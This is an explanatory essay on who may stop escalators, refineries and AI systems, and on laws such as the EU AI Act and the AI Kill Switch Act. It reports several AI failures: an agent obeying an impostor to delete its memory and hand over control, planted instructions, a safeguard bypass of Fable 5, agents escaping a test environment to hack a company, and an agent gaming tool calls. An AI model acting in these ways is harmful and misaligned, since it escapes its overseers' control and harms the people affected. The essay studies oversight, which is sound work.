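Anyone may stop an escalator. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the transit authority reminded the public, after a man's death at Davis station near Boston, that anyone may press the red button. The riders who passed the trapped man for more than twenty minutes had both the authority and the means to stop the escalator. According to Perez, two of them pulled at him briefly and then moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

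Such passivity seems unusual. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. However, a conflict is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn. The riders who pulled at him were willing to help, but they also had to think of the button. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) now advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator.

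In the second accident on that escalator, on July 31, the rider ahead of the trapped woman pressed the button. The woman escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) and Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). One quick reaction can't show that the authority's campaign worked. Trained staff can be quick too, if they are watching. WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) reports that a station manager in Washington stopped the escalators about 57 seconds after a fall.

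How many people should be able to stop a system depends on how much harm a needless stop does. Suppose one office worker has a button that pauses an AI agent's purchases. She has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an emergency and pressing the button, and she presses it needlessly once every two years. If ten such people have the button and act independently, the chance that at least one of them presses it in an emergency rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent, but needless stops rise from one every two years to five a year.

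If one emergency happens each year and costs $100,000 when nobody stops the system, the nine extra people save about $67,000 a year and cause 4.5 more needless stops. Giving them the button is worthwhile as long as a needless stop costs less than about $15,000. Pausing an office's purchases for an hour costs far less, but an emergency shutdown of a refinery could cost far more.

This calculation assumes that people decide independently. In a crowd, each person may take the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. If that lowers each person's chance of pressing the button from 30 to 5 per cent, at least one of ten people will press it in only 40 per cent of emergencies. The company would then do better to make one person responsible for the button while still letting the others press it.

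Letting anyone stop a system also invites misuse. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. London's transport byelaws set a fine for stopping an escalator except in an emergency, but a fine does not deter people who do not expect to be caught, and it is not always possible to establish who pressed a public button. Software, by contrast, can let every employee pause an agent and still record who did so.

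A stop button that anyone can press suits hazards that a layperson can recognise and machines that are safe to stop abruptly. In one of Perez's scenarios, an oven overheats under an agent's control while the only person at home is a child without an account. He proposes that the law require such equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that works without a password or technical knowledge. Using that control to stop the oven would not cancel the gas order the same agent placed that morning.

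### One person recommends, another decides

In a refinery, a mistaken shutdown can cause an accident, so it would be dangerous to let anyone trigger one. But the worker who smells gas may not know how to shut the plant down. American federal law leaves emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Other employees may refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, which protects them but does not stop the process.

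California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, explains that the new rule for refineries removed weaknesses that investigators had found in the older one. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires employers to guarantee three powers:

- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
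- Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge shut down all or part of a process because of a safety hazard.
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order that shutdown.

A California Legislature analysis of a later bill, SB 966, lists the same powers and an April 2027 deadline for employers to implement them.

This division lets many people raise an alarm but leaves the shutdown to trained operators. The operator also doesn't need permission from a manager, who may be thinking of lost production. The arrangement is weakest when an operator disregards a sound recommendation. The employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown, but the rule does not expressly require the operator to record why she kept the process running. Employees may also submit written hazard reports, anonymously if they choose, but the employer has 30 days to respond in writing, so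 these reports are useful for a problem like a corroding pipe but far too slow for a leak.

Train passengers who pull an alarm and see no response may try to escape on their own. On current British carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who may stop at once or continue to a platform where people can leave safely. In 2013, an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common ten years later, about 100 passengers got themselves out. As Perez stresses, the alarm worked in both cases, but nobody told the passengers that staff had received it.

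The property company could use the same arrangement for its heating agent. Any tenant could pause the agent's purchases, which is harmless, but could only recommend shutting off the heating, because pipes may freeze. The caretaker would decide. The tenant should see at once that the message has reached the caretaker and, within a few minutes, what she decided. If she doesn't answer, the message should go to someone else on duty.

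### When the stop itself becomes a target

Anyone who controls a stop can do harm with it, either by triggering it or by preventing it from working. Triton, the malware that investigators found in a Saudi plant's safety controllers in 2017, attacked the last automatic layer of protection before relief valves and thick walls. Three years later the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institution in connection with the malware, though Perez cautions that no court has established who was responsible. Protecting a plant from this kind of attack requires a separate safeguard that the attacker can't reprogram, such as a mechanical valve, because a password on the stop button doesn't help once the attacker has changed what the button does.

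Forged commands are a more ordinary risk. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to mislead AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat access. One researcher posed as an agent's owner. The agent refused him in a conversation where it had already dealt with him, because it detected that his account had not changed. In a new private conversation, it had no record of the earlier attempt, relied on his name and tone, and accepted him as its owner. It then followed his orders to shut down, delete its stored memory and instructions, and hand over administrative control.

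A stranger could also stop an agent without pretending to be anyone. The same agent had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of those researchers used this to demand larger and larger concessions. The agent eventually agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people. When its owner then told it to stay, it complied at once. In another case, a researcher who did not own the agent planted instructions that led it to try to persuade other agents to shut down.

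Shapira and colleagues looked for possible failures and did not measure how often they occur. Their agents also ran on experimental software and models that are no longer the newest. But Biyani and colleagues' tests showed that newer models have the same difficulty. Without a way to verify the sender, some obey fake stop requests and others ignore genuine ones.

Perez therefore wants something outside the agent to check who is giving the order and whether that person is allowed to order this particular stop. A tenant with a valid login, for example, may still have no right to shut down the boiler.

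Strict checks have their own cost, because the people who hold the keys may be unreachable in an emergency. Suppose three managers each hold a key to a stop. Each is reachable 90 per cent of the time, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of obtaining any given key during the year. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Keys needed | Chance that enough managers are reachable | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
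|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two keys instead of one makes theft about a hundred times less likely to succeed, but it leaves the company unable to act in about 3 per cent of emergencies, up from 0.1 per cent. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a stop that halts a thousand driverless cars at once, but not for one that pauses an office's purchases. If the managers keep their keys in the same password manager, the keys are no longer independent, and one theft may be enough to trigger the stop.

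Companies should also separate the power to stop an agent from other powers over it. The impostor did lasting damage mainly by having the agent delete its files and hand over control. If he had only been able to pause it, the owner could have restarted it with everything intact. A company can therefore let many people pause an agent but require stronger proof of identity to restart it, erase its records or change who controls it.

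### The provider's control as a risk to its customer

A customer may worry about who controls a stop even when that party is not an intruder. In March 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the background from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". The department demanded that the company permit all lawful uses by February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 6 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

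The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted that argument and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by the department or its contractors, posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

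Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as saying that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic further argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

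A federal court in California had ruled the other way in August, finding that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The rulings concern different legal powers, so one doesn't simply cancel the other, but Anthropic cites the conflict as a reason for rehearing. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case. He bases this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

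The disagreement is partly about whether a customer should judge a supplier by what it could do or by what it is likely to do. An army can't wait for proof of bad intent if its supplier could change or withdraw a model during an operation. But almost any company that sells software as an online service can change or withdraw its product, so judging by ability alone would count against nearly all of them. A government could then exclude a supplier for another reason, such as disagreement over the supplier's terms, and cite the supplier's technical control instead. If the government had to give notice and a chance to respond, it could still exclude a risky supplier, but such a pretext would be easier to expose.

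Customers also have milder remedies than excluding a supplier. They can negotiate a notice period before any change, keep a second provider ready, or run a copy of the model on their own machines. Running their own copy protects them best from an unwanted withdrawal, but it also removes the provider's ability to stop the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The control that lets a provider stop a dangerous model also lets it interfere with a useful one, so a contract can only settle when the provider may use that control.

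### Depending on a provider abroad

A foreign customer has to consider the provider's government as well as the provider. The American government's June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models covered even the company's own foreign employees. A company in Paris or Seoul that relied on one of these models lost access because of a decision in which it had no say. American customers lost access too, but they could take the matter to their own representatives and courts.

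*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown of this kind could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. Members of the US Congress have proposed several bills on stopping AI systems, so the concern extends beyond the June order. A second American provider is little help if the same order applies to both. For protection, a customer needs a provider in another country, a downloaded model or a way to work without AI. A customer who relies on a foreign provider is exposed to orders from that provider's government instead.

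### What stopped harmful systems in practice

Perez tried to find out who actually stops AI systems that cause harm. He took about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and excluded those in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
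|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 |

Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Automatic stops account for only 13 per cent, but this doesn't show that they are ineffective, because one that works in time often prevents the harm, leaving no incident to report. The database includes near misses but doesn't label them, so Perez can't say how many there are.

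The same bias affects the 80 per cent figure. The database collects failures, favours recent and visible cases such as deepfakes, and includes an unknown share of all incidents. Its figures therefore describe publicised failures and don't measure the chance that somebody will stop a given system.

For the incidents without a stop, Perez asked what had been missing. In 340 of them someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology. The balance depended on the type of harm:

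| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Chatbots and similar systems can also cause physical harm. They account for 18 of the 51 cases of missing technology, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice, while vehicles and robots account for 24.

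Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the initial coding. Each classified every incident without seeing the other's answers. Rules fixed in advance settled most disagreements, and Perez decided the hardest cases. The models agreed in 91 per cent of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80 per cent on what had stopped it, and in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible.

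Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The values here were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but these values are still modest. Agreement also does not guarantee a correct answer. Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answer for five.

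Some incidents are hard for anyone to classify. The study does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop, so it lists no stop for a security robot that ran into a child, although the shopping mall took its robots out of service within days. Yet it counts Uber's suspension of driverless testing in 2018 as a stop, even though that followed a fatal collision. The study classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop, but its "possible" category includes stops that would have required technology nobody had yet developed.

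One coding rule strongly affects the finding that authority was usually missing. Coders had to classify harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking legal authority, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Yet according to the same instructions, no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 incidents coded as missing authority. If those 249 counted as missing technology instead, authority would be the missing element in 257 of the 632 incidents, or 41 per cent rather than 80. If they were excluded, the share would be 67 per cent. The claim that the gap is mostly legal is therefore much less certain than the claim that most of these systems kept running.

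The result for autonomous systems depends much less on that rule, though it rests on few cases and on the less reliable labels for autonomy. Of the incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, 35 involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and the technology was missing in 30 of these. For such systems, deciding who may order a stop is not enough. The property company can give the caretaker full authority over its agent, but she can't use it if the only working control shuts down every agent the company runs.

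## What the law requires and what governments may order

The property company could ask its supplier for a control that stops a single agent, and a government could require the supplier to provide one, which would be a *duty to build* a stop. A law can also impose a *duty to use* it, for instance by requiring the company, once it learns of the broken sensor, to suspend its agent. Or it can create a *public power* that lets an official order a stop even if neither the company nor the supplier wants one.

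Each of these legal measures is weak without the others. The law may require a supplier to build a stop button, but customers may never press it. A company required to stop an agent can't do so if only the supplier has the controls. And an official's order can be no more selective than the existing controls allow, as the US government's order to Anthropic showed in June 2026.

### The stop button in European law

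The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that already fall under European safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Under paragraph 4(d), the people who oversee a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under paragraph 4(e), they must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

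A recruiter who puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist is overriding the system's decision. If the system starts rejecting everyone over fifty, she can stop it and read the applications herself. The provider must supply the system in a form that allows both, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must also help her stay aware of automation bias, although research on overrides suggests that she needs time and independent records as well.

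The heating agent would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, because heating one office building is not among the uses the Act lists. The Act would then not require it to have a stop button, even though the agent can spend the company's money.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later regulation changed the timetable for several of the duties for high-risk AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

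Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez objects that the deployer has to judge this for itself from the provider's instructions, with no independent way to discover the risk. The suspension also binds only that deployer, so if one employer suspends the recruitment system, the provider's other customers can go on using it until the provider or an authority acts.

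National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most, and can impose measures themselves if it fails to. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use, so authorities can order a company to disable a running system, but no authority may operate the stop button itself. A deadline of up to three weeks suits a biased recruitment tool better than an agent that completes an action every two seconds.

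The Act does not define a safe state. A recruitment system is presumably in one as soon as it stops ranking people, but an agent stopped halfway through a bank transfer is not. When several companies run parts of the same system, the Act also does not specify which part to stop first, who confirms that the whole system has stopped, or who may restart it. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty of its own, adds that a high-risk system should have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

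A company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes over the duty to supply a stop, even though the original company may still run the model and hold the controls. The original company must then give the new provider information and technical access, but Perez notes that these duties concern proving that the system complies with the Act, not stopping it.

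Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind most AI agents. Under Article 93, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding ones in only seven:

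| Law | Duty to build a stop | Duty to stop | Public power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | For high-risk systems | Deployers suspend risky use; providers correct or withdraw faulty systems | Authorities may order withdrawal or recall |
| South Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Only a recommendation | Companies obey an official request unless they have good cause | Head of any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
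| South Korea: Framework Act on AI | None | Companies obey an order to end a violation | Science minister, after finding a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam: Law on AI | None | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | State agencies may require suspension or recall |
| China: generative AI rules (2023) | None | Providers stop producing and spreading illegal content | Regulators may suspend the service |
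| China: human-like AI rules (2026) | None | Providers limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat | Regulators may stop the service if the provider refuses to correct it |
| California: AI Transparency Act | None | Providers revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content | Public lawyers may sue a customer who carries on |

Only the AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law apply to a running AI system itself. The others provide for cutting off a service or a customer's use of it, and the system may keep running for someone else.

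South Korea has the most direct emergency power. An agency head can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But no particular agency is responsible for such emergencies, so Perez doubts that the power would work in one. The law also recommends, but does not require, that companies build a shutdown function, so a company without one might cite that as good cause.

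Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers act first, deployers and users report it and help, and state agencies can require a suspension when necessary. During a transition period, the state can also suspend older systems that pose a risk of serious harm, even before an incident occurs. That trigger and South Korea's are the only risk triggers in the survey that don't depend on the company's own judgement.

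China's rules mainly control information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the fault, for instance by further training. The 2026 rules for services that imitate human companions come closer to providing for a general stop. They also require providers to keep records when they halt a service because of a security threat and to notify users before a service ends.

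The figure of seven out of forty is low partly because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressed to the same problem. None of them requires the company to end a conversation, even with a user in distress. Counting them as one law would raise the share from 18 to 25 per cent. The survey also leaves out laws that regulate older activities in which AI now plays a part, such as vehicle codes. California's DMV could take Waymo's cars off the freeways without an AI law. The gap is therefore widest for general-purpose models and agents, which belong to no established industry with its own regulator.

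Perez lists Britain among eight countries with no binding AI statute in July 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the country as relying on existing regulators for each sector. A British official who wanted to stop a general-purpose model would need authority from some other law.

### What developers promise about models already running

Company policies fill little of this gap. Three leading developers have published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, but none sets out when staff should stop a model that customers are already using. According to Perez, all three concern decisions to develop or release a model. Anthropic's policy, in its July 2026 version, commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's calls for withholding a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's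 commits the company to halting further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Microsoft's more general 2022 standard goes a little further, requiring developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version and how long the change would take to reach everyone. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, they must either stop offering it for that purpose, fix the problem or discontinue the system.

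Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are unacceptable. But each company decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable.

Companies can do more than they have promised. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities involving the model if they did not meet stricter security controls, and it confined the model to isolated test environments, though development continued. A company can make such a decision within hours, but it can also reverse the decision when the pause becomes expensive, and no outsider could hold the company to it.

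### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that diverted requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards. With certain prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

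After learning of Amazon's report, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available.

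Export controls were poorly suited to the danger. They restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, but the government was worried that someone could get around the model's safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the controls would have blocked a hospital's security team in Lyon but still allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 with the same bypass.

Anthropic disputed the government's evidence. It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had described the bypass only verbally. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that the bypass was narrow, and that nobody had reported a harmful result. It wrote that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. In later tests of other models, it found that several less capable ones could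 identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. Someone else might use a method that gets routine work from a powerful model to get something more harmful. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government never published the directive and, as Perez notes, never stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't compare its reasons with the company's reply.

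Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, at the price of flagging harmless coding requests more often. The models then returned in stages:

- On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Its letter did not mention a change for Fable 5.
- On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change.
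- On July 1, Fable 5 became available around the world again.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but it had few users and the government knew who they were. The stages resemble the return of the 737 MAX, with a repair, a test by government experts and then a gradual reopening. No law required any of these steps, and nobody had told Anthropic beforehand what it would have to show. Customers could not plan for the return either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the blackout as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers.

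### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

California had come close to requiring a shutdown capability two years earlier. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The shutdown would have covered a model's training, the model itself and every version of it under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use the capability and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability. The bill would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown.

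Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them. That day he also announced other measures, including a law requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to do more to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 as H.R. 9917, is the first American proposal to give the government power over AI systems already in operation. It has a Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, and a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would cover companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, offer it to others online, and earn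 at least $500 million a year from it. Purely academic, personal and non-commercial services would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, which would let them reflect changes in the cost of computing.

Each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means that the model produces no further output.
2. End users' access to the system.
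3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The property company is far too small to fall under the bill, but the provider of its model probably would. The third measure would be the most useful against a single malicious customer. None of the four measures would stop the two orders in the heating agent's queue, because the agent program runs on the property company's own server.

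The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
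- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

The bill makes an exception for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and for other structured tests. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) connects the bill with the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI could argue that the exception covers those agents because they were still taking part in a test. The government could answer that a test is no longer structured once the agents escape onto the internet. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill that says whether the exception still applies after an escape.

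The June withdrawal fits the list even less well. Fable 5 did what a user asked after the user got round its safeguards, and nobody reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage, so the Secretary probably couldn't have ordered a stop under this bill. But the definition of loss of control seems too wide. Cursor's coding agent learned to make broken tool calls on purpose, a goal its makers did not intend. Read literally, the definition could make the same habit in a large enough model a covered incident, although a small change to the agent's training fixed it.

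A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the fine would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and the government might need a court order to make the company obey.

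In August, Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill before the end of the year, arguing that models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Feldgoise and colleagues list other recent kill switch proposals, including a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a bill by Representative Kean. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

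### California's second attempt

In September, two years after his veto, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most capable models, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). The recommendations appeared on November 18 and are summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would need shutdown procedures verified by a third party, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

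California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But that law doesn't give the officials who receive a report the power to stop the model. If the legislature enacted the recommendations, developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism and officials could order its use. This combination would go further than SB 1047.

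Independent testing may matter as much as the shutdown power. In June, most of the public evidence about Fable 5 came from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. The September order also told agencies to speed up two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and one on a state register of AI auditors. An official who can consult an assessor who already knows the model has less need to choose between the company's claims and a competitor's alarming report.

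### Why governments want the power

A government power to issue emergency orders would apply even to a provider that keeps a dangerous model running to protect its revenue. It would also let an official order the model's provider, the cloud company and the deployer to act together, whereas the group that fought the Conficker worm had to rely on goodwill. Perez wants emergency orders to apply to companies that supply computing power or host models, which no current AI law covers.

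Governments also act without a dedicated law. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order on AI issued earlier that month gave the government no power to halt a model and expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing. Without legislation, the government can still tell companies to stop, but there are no agreed grounds for doing so and no fixed way for companies to object. Anthropic disputed the Commerce Department's order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

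*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. The poll supports doing something about dangerous AI, but it is poor evidence for any particular shutdown power, because people who fear AI can also distrust the officials who would hold that power.

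### Objections and possible limits

Frazier considers it "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A narrow trigger, such as one requiring ten deaths, may come too late, while a vague one gives officials too much freedom. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the Californian proposal as covering systems that state officials "deem dangerous", a phrase that a statute would need to define much more tightly.

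One remedy is a law that allows a short pause on weak evidence and requires stronger evidence for each extension. Suppose shutting down a model costs its users $2 million an hour, and officials fear an attack that would do $10 billion of harm. If a one-hour pause would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 0.02 per cent. A nineteen-day pause would cost $912 million, so the probability would have to be above about 9 per cent. This remedy helps only if experts can learn something during the pause, and a court would have to watch for officials who repeatedly renew it on the same evidence.

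Stopping a widely used model also harms people unconnected to the incident. Anthropic wrote that the June order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules. When the Secretary issues an order, however, the bill requires only that the measures be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Congress could also require the Secretary to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause when issuing an order.

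In June, a filter for the reported technique would have been the least disruptive measure, but Anthropic had to train one first. The bill would have the department consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures in advance, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

A government might also use the power against a company it dislikes. The June order came during what Axios calls a "bitter four-month standoff" between the administration and Anthropic, which included the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company as a supplier. This doesn't prove that the order had a political motive, and the bypass was real. But because the evidence was secret and the government stated no legal basis, it could not convincingly rebut the suspicion. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on every order. The Secretary of Homeland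 Security would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but all three serve the same president. An independent technical body that had to confirm the incident within a day or two would be a stronger check.

Under the bill, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary gave no answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If a petition suspended the order, any company could keep a dangerous system running by filing one. But the bill sets the court no deadline, and a developer that wins after two months may already have lost its customers to a competitor.

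An order that expires automatically would protect the company better than a court victory that comes late. Perez proposes that an emergency order should name the activity it stops, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. It should also state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date or conditions for restarting, so a company could fix the fault, prove that it had done so, and still need the Secretary's permission to restart the model.

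## Stopping automated systems that manage the environment

A government order may take hours or days to reach a running system. Software that controls cooling plants, wind turbines or flood gates can do harm much sooner, so its designers have to decide in advance who or what can stop it. Their choice also affects who suffers when the software does too little or too much.

| | Data-centre cooling | Eagle cameras at a wind farm | Storm surge barrier |
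|---|---|---|---|
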